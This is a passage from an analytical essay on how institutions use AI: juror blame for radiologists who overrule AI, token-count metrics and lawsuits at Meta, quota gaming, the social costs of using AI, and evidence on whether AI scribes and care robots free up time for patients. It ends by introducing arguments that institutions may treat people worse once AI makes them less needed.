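In every row, the radiologist made the same mistake with the same scan. In the brain-bleed case, the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points when an AI had caught the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, this made no clear difference unless jurors knew that the AI was rarely wrong when it cleared a scan. In that case, only a third blamed the radiologist, presumably because they thought a bleed that such a reliable AI had missed must have been hard to see.

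The jurors' reaction isn't obviously unreasonable. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning had a chance to reconsider that a doctor working alone didn't have, and people might react just as strongly if the warning had come from a colleague. None of the five conditions included a human second reader, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of ignoring good advice.

The standard is unfair because of how cases reach a court. Suppose the program flags 20 scans and half of the alarms are false. A radiologist who overrules it on the ten healthy patients spares them further tests, and nobody sues. If she also overrules it on one of the others, that patient's lawyer will tell the jury that the program flagged the bleed. Jurors therefore see only cases in which the AI was right, and they won't know how often it is wrong unless somebody tells them. Telling them removed the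 extra blame altogether in the brain-bleed case but helped much less in the cancer case. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that the same team published in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's alert. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and found nothing either time. Nearly 75% of participants thought the first radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the second.

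Reading the scan twice didn't help this patient, but it showed that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion and then taken the alert seriously. Jurors seem to care about that as well as about the result. To get this protection, a hospital would need a radiologist to read every scan unaided first, because nobody knows in advance which scans the program will flag. The software could then save hardly any time.

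Radiologists would be safer agreeing with the AI. Baird points out that if they disagree with it and turn out to be wrong, this will be used against them, and that their caution then puts patients through needless tests and worry. naviHealth's coordinators, who allegedly risked discipline if patients' stays strayed from nH Predict's projections, had a similar reason not to trust their own judgement. Radiologists may be under this pressure even if their hospital has never told them to follow the software.

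(Mock jurors read a short description and answer a question. Real ones listen to expert witnesses for days and then argue with one another, so the percentages are a guide to first reactions rather than to verdicts.)

### Counting tokens

AI models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers often charge by the token, so every employer who buys AI has a running count of how much each employee uses it. The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) quotes a critic who thinks this count became a measure of staff because chief executives didn't know how to tell who was good with AI, so they looked at who was using the most tokens.

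Meta is the best-documented case. In 2025 its head of personnel told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation the following year (Fortune, 2026). eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* reports that AI use went on to affect promotions and bonuses. An employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models, that covered more than 85,000 colleagues. It listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend".

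Engineers at Meta told The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse* that many developers were running an AI agent that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little or nothing, a practice known in the industry as *tokenmaxxing*. They also blamed overuse of AI for outages. Amazon had an internal ranking too, KiroRank, and developers there kept agents busy with unnecessary tasks, according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026). Amazon has since abolished the ranking.

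Gaming a token count takes less effort than gaming a count of queries. An employee at the Chinese medical-device company had to sit and type the same question again and again, and complaints reached headquarters within three months. A developer can leave an agent running overnight, and the employer pays for the tokens. Cornelißen reports that a memo sent to about 6,000 Meta employees in June 2026 warned of internal AI costs running into billions. Meta's staff had used 73.7 trillion tokens in a little over 30 days, or roughly 900 million each.

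The employee who built Meta's leaderboard had already taken it down in April, two days after the press reported on it. Meta told Fortune that it hadn't asked the employee to remove it. A separate official dashboard for software engineers remained.

In July, 26 employees sued Meta, which had decided to lay off them and about 8,000 people in all, a tenth of its workforce. Their main allegation, according to Ortutay and Olson (2026) in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, is that Meta chose people partly by token dashboards, keystroke data and rankings that an algorithm had helped to produce, and made no allowance for time away. All 26 had taken legally protected leave, including eight women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men who had taken parental leave. One man says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would put him on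 the layoff list.

Meta replied that the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. An internal memo had described the layoffs as a way to become more efficient and offset other investments, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026). In July, a judge declined to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The judge may reconsider if more evidence emerges about AI's role, according to Free Press Journal's *'Cannot Stop Job Cuts'*.

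Whatever the court decides, the allegation shows how a count of AI use could go wrong. If an engineer uses 30 million tokens a month and spends four months of the year on parental leave, her yearly total is 240 million. A colleague with identical habits who works all year reaches 360 million, so a ranking by yearly totals would put her far below him. An employer can correct this by dividing by the months worked, but that doesn't help someone who keeps working through an illness that slows him down. For him, the employer has to set the number aside and review his case individually, because his standing in the company, meaning what he can claim from it, shouldn't shrink with his output. The plaintiffs say that the law required such a review and that Meta never did one.

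Meta dropped the measure at the start of September. In a memo, two executives told engineers that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Managers are to assess the quality and speed of people's work and the complexity of the problems they work on. According to a Chinese news report, 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, the memo also mentioned that AI agents now help with 93% of code changes at Meta. When use is that widespread, measuring who uses AI does little to distinguish employees from one another.

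A Meta spokesman called the change a clarification and said the company had always judged people by their contributions. Some employees told WIRED that the change was small but welcome, though they expect managers to keep wanting signs that they are comfortable with AI. Meta is also encouraging employees to try an agent called Hatch, which uses more tokens than the earlier tools. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* presents this as inconsistent with telling them to use fewer tokens.

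Cost seems a likelier reason for the retreat than any new respect for employees, because companies that hadn't been sued changed course too. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* describes limits at Atlassian, Adobe and Amazon, among others, and its *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft has set budgets as well. The software company Red Hat reportedly allows each developer $300 worth of tokens a month. An engineer admired in March for a huge token count would be seen as an expense by autumn, without having changed how he worked. If an institution's view of people consists of what it records and ranks them by, this part of the view reversed in about six months, so token counts probably never reflected a settled idea of what employees are worth.

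An American engineer could object to the leaderboard only after it existed, but a German employer couldn't have introduced one so easily. Cornelißen explains that German employees elect works councils, which have a say over any technology capable of monitoring individual performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way.

### What a smaller quota changed

Press reports can show that people game a target, but not how their work changes when the target falls. The medical-device company is more useful for that because Gong and colleagues could read the queries and compare branches.

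The original quota of 200 queries a month got people to try the assistant. By the end of June 2025, 59% of employees had used it at least once, up from 15% before the order. But many rushed to meet the quota at the end of the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7 to 8%. Of the employees who used the assistant, 95% stopped at 220 queries or fewer.

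Cutting the quota from 200 queries to 100 reduced the share of repeated or off-task queries from 31% to 18%. Users were also more willing to continue after meeting the target. A quarter of them exceeded the new quota by more than 10%, compared with only 5% under the old one.

In the comparison between branches, nearly all the lost queries were repeats or off-task. The change in the total number of useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero, and the number with the highest score for job relevance rose by 11 or 12 a month per employee. Even employees who had tried the assistant before it was mandatory cut back on junk queries, so the quota had been distorting the behaviour of people who liked the tool.

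The 7% rise in sales is less certain than the other findings. It comes from more than 500 salespeople in eight branches, the only employees whose individual results could be compared. Gong and colleagues can't tell whether the salespeople sold more because they wasted less time or because they used the assistant better. Either way, the company had been counting queries, which employees could make without doing the company any good. Headquarters apparently didn't know this when it lowered the quota, because the branches had complained only about the time and effort that 200 queries took.

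### Paying for the help

Several experiments suggest that using AI a lot can put people at a disadvantage, even if employers also punish those who use it too little.

Jin Kim and colleagues found that people pay a worker less for a piece of work if the worker used AI, even when the quality is the same. Participants said they paid less because the worker deserved less credit. The reduction was smaller where a contract made pay harder to cut.

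Participants were paying partly for effort and skill, which doesn't fit the idea that institutions care only about output. An employer who cared only about output would pay the same for the same advertisement however the designer made it, and might even prefer a designer who needed an hour instead of a day. Considering effort and skill is a more human way to value work than counting units, but it isn't kinder to the designer whose pay the participants cut.

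In four experiments in 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and that observers did judge AI users that way. Managers who didn't use AI themselves were less inclined to hire a candidate who did, but managers who often used it preferred such candidates.

Both sets of studies mostly asked people to judge others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested what workers do when they expect to be judged. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort images into categories. They answered, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would review the results and help choose the 30% who would get a second job at double pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the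 specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers whose switching was visible switched less often, in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% because they turned down help that would, on average, have made them more accurate. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers didn't improve, and neither did their judgment about when to take the AI's advice.

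They did this even though Almog had told them that the specialist was to judge them only on their expected accuracy in another round of the same task, again with AI. Telling them that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform didn't help either. When he let workers choose which quality their public feedback should emphasise, those whose feedback would also reveal their AI use were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement. They seem to have feared looking unable to make up their own minds.

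The fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another and paid them according to how accurate their partner was, so they had no financial reason to care about anything else. They still marked people down for relying on AI. Accepting three more of its recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

Nobody in these studies was both pressed to use AI more and looked down on for using it. The pressure came from Meta and the medical-device company, while the disapproval came from participants in experiments. An engineer at Meta in early 2026 probably worked for people who used AI all day, and Reif and colleagues' results suggest that they would have been the least likely to think less of him for using it. The social penalty may well fade in offices where everybody uses AI and persist where it is still a choice.

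Doctors come closest to a double bind. Jurors blame a radiologist more for overruling an AI that was right. Almog also cites a vignette study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues (2025), in which physicians thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Deferring to the software is therefore safer for a doctor in court, but being seen to rely on it can lose her the respect of other doctors. She might defer and keep quiet about it, which would leave her hospital with a poor idea of how its doctors make decisions.

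### Proving that a machine can't do the job

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that teams asking for more people must first show why they can't do the work with AI. Later that month Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, announced a similar rule that teams could add staff only if they couldn't automate more of their work. Duolingo would also gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Both companies said they would consider AI use in performance reviews, so employees would be assessed on how they used AI while also facing the threat of being replaced by it.

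Shopify's rule required managers to justify new jobs but didn't require any employee to prove they were better than a chatbot, so in that respect it was milder than a leaderboard. Companies required this kind of justification long before AI, and for decades many asked whether a supplier abroad could do the work for less. A company that hires cautiously may also have fewer people to lay off later.

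The burden of proof matters, though, when a manager must show that AI can't do a job before hiring a person. Suppose a customer-service team of ten wants an eleventh member. Its manager tests an AI on last month's enquiries, and it resolves 80% of them. The other 20% are mostly from people who are angry, confused or grieving, and they take up most of the team's day. The manager can show how long these conversations last, but she will find it harder to show their value. She must also show that the AI can't handle them, even though it may be much better by the time the new colleague starts. Somebody who asks for the software usually has an easier case to make, because they can cite its price and success rate.

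AI may cost more than managers assumed. Fortune (2026) reported that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said computing costs his team far more than its employees do, and that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Catanzaro leads deep-learning research, which needs far more computing than customer service does. But a rule that makes teams justify using people and not software would miss any case where the AI costs more than a person. A company that only wanted to save money would make managers prove that a person couldn't do the work more cheaply than the AI.

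These rules are known mainly from chief executives' announcements, which are weak evidence of what managers then did. A manager who wants to hire can write a paragraph explaining why AI can't do the job, then hire as before. Existing employees may still conclude that they are replaceable, since any argument for using AI instead of a new hire applies equally to them. Gizmodo cites a Reuters report that Meta had planned to cut up to 60% of its staff in some areas but didn't because the AI software meant to replace them had too many bugs.

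## Whether automation frees attention for care

Many supporters of automation hope that machines will do the clerical work and leave people more time for one another. For example, a customer-service team that handed its simple enquiries to software could spend the whole day on people who are angry, confused or grieving. If these supporters are right, an institution could give people more attention after adopting AI, even if it bought the software only to save money.

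The American cardiologist Eric Topol made the best-known case that automation can free attention for care in *Deep Medicine* (2019). He argued that the most valuable thing AI could give doctors is time to listen to patients and examine them properly. He also warned that administrators would fill that time with more appointments unless doctors resisted. Health services tend to repeat his hope but leave out his warning. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH-led trial of AI-scribe technology shows ‘transformative’ benefits for patients and clinicians* (2025) promises "nearly a quarter more time with patients" and quotes a British health minister saying that such tools improve human connection.

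Spelled out, the claim has four steps:

1. The software saves the worker time.
2. The worker keeps that time, because nobody fills it with other work.
3. The worker spends it on the patient or client.
4. That person is better cared for as a result.

Most of the evidence comes from ambient AI scribes, whose draft notes the clinician still has to check.

### How much time a scribe saves

The largest study is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), which compares 1,809 clinicians who got access to a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, across five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, access to a scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes writing notes (about 10%) and 13.4 fewer minutes on the electronic record as a whole (about 3%). Time on the record outside working hours hardly changed,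 so clinicians didn't clearly gain free time in the evenings.

Clinicians saved less time on the whole record than on notes, so some of the time saved on notes probably went into other record work. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used it to check documents, follow up test results and answer patients' messages. Some of this work is also care, even though the patient isn't present.

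Several summaries have misreported these figures. Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, puts the saving at 16 minutes per encounter. At that rate, a clinician with 16 appointments would save more than four hours a day, but the adopters had previously spent only about 2.7 hours on notes. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* opens by presenting the 13-minute saving on the whole record as a saving on documentation. It later reports half an extra visit per eight-hour day, but the figure is per week.

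At four of the five health systems, eligible clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Two randomised trials avoid this problem.

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes or to write notes as usual. After two months, physicians using the Nabla scribe had cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group, according to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). The change with the other scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, was too small to distinguish from chance. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, but the control group's also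 fell by 18 seconds, which leaves a reduction of 23 seconds attributable to the scribe.

However, physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole gain came from those visits, it would be about 78 seconds per note Nabla drafted.

In the other trial, 66 practitioners in two American states started using a scribe at different times, in a random order. They spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes with it, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They also seemed to do half an hour less work outside working hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the most extreme 3% of daily observations.

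AI scribes save time, though usually less than advertised, and some save hardly any. Clinicians who use them more save more time. In the five health systems, those who used the scribe for at least half of their visits spent 27.3 fewer minutes on notes per eight scheduled hours, but only 32% of clinicians with access used it that often.

### Seconds per patient

If a clinician gave every saved minute back to patients, the time each patient gained would depend on how long appointments lasted, which Rotenstein and colleagues don't report. The table is therefore based on the assumption that eight scheduled hours contain only back-to-back appointments of equal length. It uses the time saved on the whole record, rather than on notes alone, because time that moves from notes to the inbox isn't available for patients.

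| Length of appointment | Patients in eight hours | Extra time for each, all adopters (13.4 minutes saved) | Extra time for each, primary care (25.0 minutes saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 32 | 25 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 24 | 34 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 50 seconds | 94 seconds |

Half a minute is long enough to ask whether the patient wanted to mention anything else, but not to deal with the answer.

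Clinicians with a scribe also had 0.49 more visits a week relative to those without one. Before they had the scribe, they averaged 28.2 visits a week. If each appointment lasted half an hour, that would be 14.1 scheduled hours, over which they would save 23.6 minutes. The extra visits would take up 14.7 of those minutes (62%), leaving 19 seconds for each existing patient instead of 50.

The 62% doesn't depend on the half-hour assumption, because shorter appointments would shrink the weekly saving and the time taken by extra visits in the same proportion. It does depend on the estimate of extra visits, which is imprecise. Across its confidence interval, the extra visits would absorb between about a fifth of the saving and all of it. They may also have used less time than this suggests, because Rotenstein and colleagues think some of them filled slots that would otherwise have stayed empty,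 which would have taken no time from other patients.

(The "extra" visits are also relative. In the raw averages, both groups saw fewer patients than before, and the adopters' numbers simply fell less.)

Primary care clinicians saved the most time on health records among the three broad specialties, but their visits didn't clearly rise. On the central estimates, extra visits took up only about a tenth of the time saved. The rest could have gone to patients, but the study didn't measure how clinicians used it.

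### Who ends up with the time

Shand and Morris (2026), who are evaluating AI scribes for England's National Health Service (NHS), find the same gap throughout the research on these tools. In *Ambient voice technology in health care*, they write that most studies measure only the minutes saved. They add that, without planning, clinicians often use the saved time as breathing space rather than for an extra appointment. Researchers who study other kinds of work have looked more closely at how people use the saved time, and have reached opposite conclusions.

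Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI made work more intense. Ye spent eight months observing a 200-employee American technology company and conducted more than 40 interviews. *Harvard Business Review* published the findings in February 2026, and Ye described them in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school.

Employees there took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that no one would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which filled the pauses in their day. They also kept several jobs going at once, with AI working in the background during meetings. Managers often hadn't asked for any of this. People enjoyed it in the moment, but when they looked back on their work overall, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye fears a cycle in which extra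 output becomes expected.

Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Those who had used generative AI at work in the past week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But people who saved more time didn't produce more, and the correlation was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job. Workers who saved time were also more satisfied, even when their output hadn't changed.

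Neither study is conclusive, because Ye and Ranganathan watched one company with no comparison group, and the Korean workers estimated for themselves how much time they saved. But both results are plausible, because the jobs differ. At a technology company there is always another feature to build, and an ambitious employee can start on it. Suh and Oh think many of their respondents had a fixed amount of work, and someone in that position can finish early and rest.

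Care work has some of both. An outpatient doctor's list of appointments for the day is fixed, but in an emergency department the queue supplies the next patient at once. In the London emergency department that took part in Great Ormond Street's trial, staff saved an average of 6 minutes per note and 47 minutes per shift. Economists then modelled what this would be worth nationally, on the assumption that 80% of the saved time would go to additional patients. On that assumption about 9 minutes would remain, or a little over a minute for each of the eight or so patients whose notes produced the saving. (The American emergency departments that sorted patients faster with triage software also used their shorter stays to see more people.)

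Using the time saved to see more patients isn't necessarily worse for them than giving each one more attention. A woman who has waited five hours with a broken wrist would rather see a doctor now than know that everyone ahead of her is getting an unhurried conversation. Both are forms of care, but the same minute can't go to both. A UK government press release on AI scribes lists more people seen in emergency departments, shorter appointments and more time focused on the patient, without mentioning the trade-off.

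Health systems also have to pay for the software. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that the scribe brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician, through more visits and perhaps fuller billing. None of the five systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. A commentary published alongside the study, quoted in The Medical Republic, warns that systems which rely on more visits to justify the cost "risk squandering the benefits of time savings". Whether clinicians keep the time they save is therefore partly a budget decision, which a hospital could reverse in any financial year.

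### Attention without extra minutes

A doctor who types while a patient talks spends time with the patient but gives them little attention. An AI scribe could let the doctor give more attention even if it saved no time, and the evidence for this benefit is stronger than the evidence for saving time.

Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results for 104 clinicians and 2,095 consultations. At five sites in and around London, an observer in the consulting room recorded what the clinician was doing. Clinicians spent a median of 70.0% of the consultation on direct care without an AI scribe and 86.5% with one. The median consultation also got shorter, from 18.4 minutes to 16.9.

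The phrase "nearly a quarter more time" comes from the share of the consultation spent on direct care, which rose by nearly a quarter. But consultations also got shorter, so the time spent on direct care rose by less. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 12.9 minutes of direct care before and 14.6 after, a gain of about 1 minute 45 seconds, or 14%.

Even those minutes weren't all new conversation, because observers counted direct care only when the clinician was talking to the patient or examining them and doing nothing else. If a patient described her headaches for three minutes, that time would count in full if a scribe took the notes, but not if the doctor typed while she talked. With the scribe, she gained a doctor who was looking at her, which is much closer to what Topol wanted than a longer appointment with a doctor who is typing.

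The trial had weaknesses. Every clinician worked first without the scribe and then with it, so other changes over those months could have affected the result. Everyone in the room knew whether the scribe was in use. The observers' figures leave out work done after the patient had gone, when some clinicians would have checked the draft. In an earlier, smaller trial at the same hospital, direct care rose from 71% to 80%, with no change in the length of appointments.

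In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, physicians using ambient scribes said they could keep eye contact, nod, and let patients talk without steering them back to the next box on the form. One thought that patients with mental health problems felt "more heard". Another said it had become easier to be patient with people who arrive with a long list of complaints, whom British doctors call heart-sink patients.

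The trial with 66 practitioners comes closest to testing whether a scribe changes how clinicians see patients. It used a standard questionnaire on exhaustion and "interpersonal disengagement", which includes feeling less empathy for patients and less connected to them. Scores fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale when practitioners had the scribe. If some doctors distance themselves from patients to cope, as Haslam's review suggested, less exhausted doctors may need less distance. But the published result combines exhaustion with disengagement, so most of the fall could come from reduced exhaustion. The practitioners also rated themselves, knowing when they had the scribe.

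Burnout seems to fall by more than the time saved can explain. UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* describes a survey of over 250 clinicians at six American health systems, in which the share reporting burnout dropped from about 52% to 39% after they started using an AI scribe. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such modest time savings are unlikely to account for all of the change. Perhaps the relief comes from no longer having to listen and write at the same time. People may also feel better for a while whenever their employer finally addresses a problem they have complained about for years.

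### What patients notice

If doctors are paying more attention, patients ought to notice. The results here are weaker.

*The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) analysed surveys from 8,120 patients at Emory University's clinics in Atlanta. Patients whose clinician used an AI scribe were slightly more satisfied with the amount of time they got, with an odds ratio of 1.13. If 70% of patients gave the top rating without a scribe, about 72.5% would do so with one. The study found no difference in the other five outcomes, which included communication and overall interaction. When a study tests six outcomes, one will quite often pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, so even the small improvement is uncertain.

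Other surveys are similarly mixed. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that in a network of emergency departments, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening after visits with an AI scribe, compared with 76.6% after visits without one. Patients seen with a scribe were no more likely to recommend the department. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in satisfaction at one American medical group. Great Ormond Street found no significant difference in overall satisfaction either.

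Patients may still have gained something. Those in London rated their consultations very highly even without the scribe, which left little room for improvement, and only about a third or fewer filled in the survey. They may also be judging things that a scribe can't affect, such as whether the doctor knew what was wrong. Patients who are used to watching doctors type might not rate them lower for it.

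One London patient liked that the doctor gave them full attention instead of "tapping away at the computer". Another said, "I made fewer irrelevant asides - know it was recorded." Patients often bring up what is really worrying them as an aside, so a doctor could miss something she needs to hear if recording makes them stick to the point, though she might be glad that they do.

Patients' ratings from the UCLA trial would be a better test, because the trial randomly assigned scribes to physicians. UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) describes a plan to compare patients' ratings of how well those physicians explained things, listened and showed respect for what patients had to say, and whether they spent enough time with them. The question about respect is especially relevant to patients' standing. The registry entry, last edited in January 2026, contains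 no results.

Better care requires an accurate record as well as a pleasant visit. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that the AI scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. Checking for these mistakes before signing the note takes up some of the time saved. A doctor who skips the check keeps that time but may leave an error in the patient's record, such as a missing allergy.

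### Notes about families

A mistake can matter even more in social work, where a council may rely on a written assessment to decide whether an old man gets a carer or whether a child stays at home. Many British councils now give their social workers tools that record a home visit and draft the assessment. The tools are appealing because social workers spend much of the week writing, and a mother explaining why she left her children alone may find it hard to talk to somebody who is filling in a form.

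In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published findings from interviews with social workers who use these tools. Many said the tools saved them time and let them concentrate on the person in front of them. But some had found serious errors, including a summary that wrongly suggested a client was having suicidal thoughts. The time they spent checking a draft ranged from a couple of minutes to an hour.

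Social workers who spend an hour checking AI-generated notes may not save any time, and checking for only two minutes saves time but puts the client at risk. A false line about suicide can stay on file for years, and a different social worker who later reads it has no way to know that the client never said it. The client might not find out what the record contains until she asks why the council has refused her something.

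Writing up a visit is also part of the job in a way that typing during a medical consultation usually isn't. A social worker describing a household has to decide what she thinks is going on there, and may realise while writing that the boyfriend answered every question she put to the daughter. She could notice this while reading an AI-written draft, but a fluent draft gives her less reason to stop and think. Interviews can show that this worries social workers, but finding out whether their judgement gets worse would require comparing actual decisions made with and without the software.

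### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Care robots are meant to save time on the physical work of looking after people, as AI scribes do on typing. Japan, which has an ageing population and a shortage of care workers, has spent heavily on the robots.

*Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes the anthropologist James Wright's fieldwork at a Japanese care home that tried out three robots. Staff stopped using Hug, a lifting machine meant to protect their backs, within days because wheeling it from room to room left them less time with residents. Residents liked Paro, a furry robotic seal that responds to stroking, but one became so attached that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it, and carers had to monitor how people treated it. The third, a humanoid robot called Pepper, led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it, copy its movements and repeat its instructions so that residents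 would join in.

The robots in Wright's account therefore failed at the first step of the chain, saving time, because someone had to move, clean, charge and supervise them. They mostly displaced conversation and company, the part of the job they were supposed to leave time for.

The economists Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston studied many more homes and came to a more favourable conclusion. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), they found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and had less trouble keeping them. Their residents also spent less time in physical restraints and had fewer pressure sores, which come from lying too long in one position. Better-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, so the robots might not explain all of these differences. But restraints and pressure sores, unlike satisfaction scores, are direct measures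 of harm to residents, and homes that bought robots just to cut staff wouldn't normally have ended up with more staff.

The two accounts differ in the machines they cover as well as in their methods. In the economists' data, the link with employment was strongest for monitoring robots, such as sensors that alert staff when a resident is getting out of bed. These sensors need little looking after. A night carer can let a resident sleep instead of opening the door every hour, and can reach him before he falls, so the carer is less tempted to strap him in. Hug, by contrast, took over lifting, during which carers were already touching and talking to residents. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would have removed some of that contact, although a back injury would also limit the attention a carer could give.

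### Work that depends on being seen

The four-step claim assumes that managers can separate the paperwork from the care and hand only the paperwork to a machine. The sociologist Allison Pugh doubts that they can separate the two as cleanly as engineers suppose. For *The Last Human Job* (2024), she interviewed and observed therapists, teachers, doctors, chaplains, hairdressers and others whose work depends on what she calls *connective labour*, which means seeing another person and showing them that you have understood. For example, a good teacher explaining fractions also lets a boy know that she can tell he is frightened of getting them wrong.

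Pugh describes how employers made this work harder before they bought any AI. They gave practitioners scripts and checklists, cut the time they had with each person, and required them to record everything. Even hospital chaplains had to enter their visits in a computer. An AI scribe removes some of the typing, but institutions still want the data, and a hospital that can get a complete note without any effort from the doctor may well ask for a longer one.

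Pugh also criticizes the arguments for automating connection itself. Some engineers told her that a machine is better than nothing for people who can't get a therapist. Others thought it better than a human, because people will admit things to software that they would be ashamed to tell a person. A third group said that people and machines are better together, since the machine can do the routine part. Topol makes this last argument too. Pugh worries that the money-saving version will prevail, so that the rich keep their human doctors and teachers while everyone else gets an app.

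One fair objection to Pugh is that software can make people feel understood. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people who described a personal situation felt more heard when they received AI-written replies than when they received replies from human strangers. The effect weakened when they learned that an AI was the author. This partly supports Pugh, because it shows that people want somebody to have understood them as well as the right words. But the study also weakens her case, because the strangers did a worse job of finding those words, and a tired clinician with eight minutes per patient may do even worse.

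If Pugh is right about what the work consists of, then the last step of the claim needs more than spare time. Whoever has the time must also know the patient, or be able to get to know them, and must be allowed to spend it on something that won't appear in any figures. A doctor who sees the same families for years can do a great deal with an extra minute, while a locum who will never meet the patient again can do less, though she can still use it to pay attention to the patient.

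Managers can protect the time that is saved. A primary care clinic with 24 patients in an eight-hour day needs 24 minutes to give each patient one more minute, and primary care clinicians in the American study saved 25. The clinic could write the extra minute into the schedule so that nobody later mistakes it for spare capacity. It would then have to accept that the scribe brings in no extra revenue from visits and that the benefit may not show up in a satisfaction survey.

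## Whether institutions treat people well only because they need them

Some writers on AI think employers and governments have treated ordinary people decently mainly because they needed them, and that AI will soon make people less necessary. These writers doubt that institutions will do much for people that earns the institution nothing, such as a clinic adding an extra minute to every appointment.

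Two texts from 2025 made this dependence argument well known. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their own societies without any AI trying to seize power. It would be enough for firms, governments and audiences to keep choosing AI over people for work, decisions, art and companionship whenever it is more competitive. They think economies and states have served human interests only because neither could run without human participation.

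Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) is more concerned with incentives. Drago and Laine think states and companies care about people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten their hold on power, by voting or by revolt. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because a competitor would otherwise have hired them. (A footnote adds that this was true until AI became good at programming.)

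The argument needs four premises, of which the last often goes unstated:

1. Institutions have treated people decently largely because they needed their work, taxes and consent.
2. AI can supply much of the work.
3. An institution that needs people less has less reason to treat them well.
4. Nothing else will protect them well enough.

Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a girl's education, which raises her earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $240,000. If AI can do most of what she learned to do and her education adds only $2,000 a year, the government gets back $24,000. It might still pay for her education, but at a loss. Drago and Laine argue that parents will probably still want human teachers, but the state will have lost its financial reason to fund the school.

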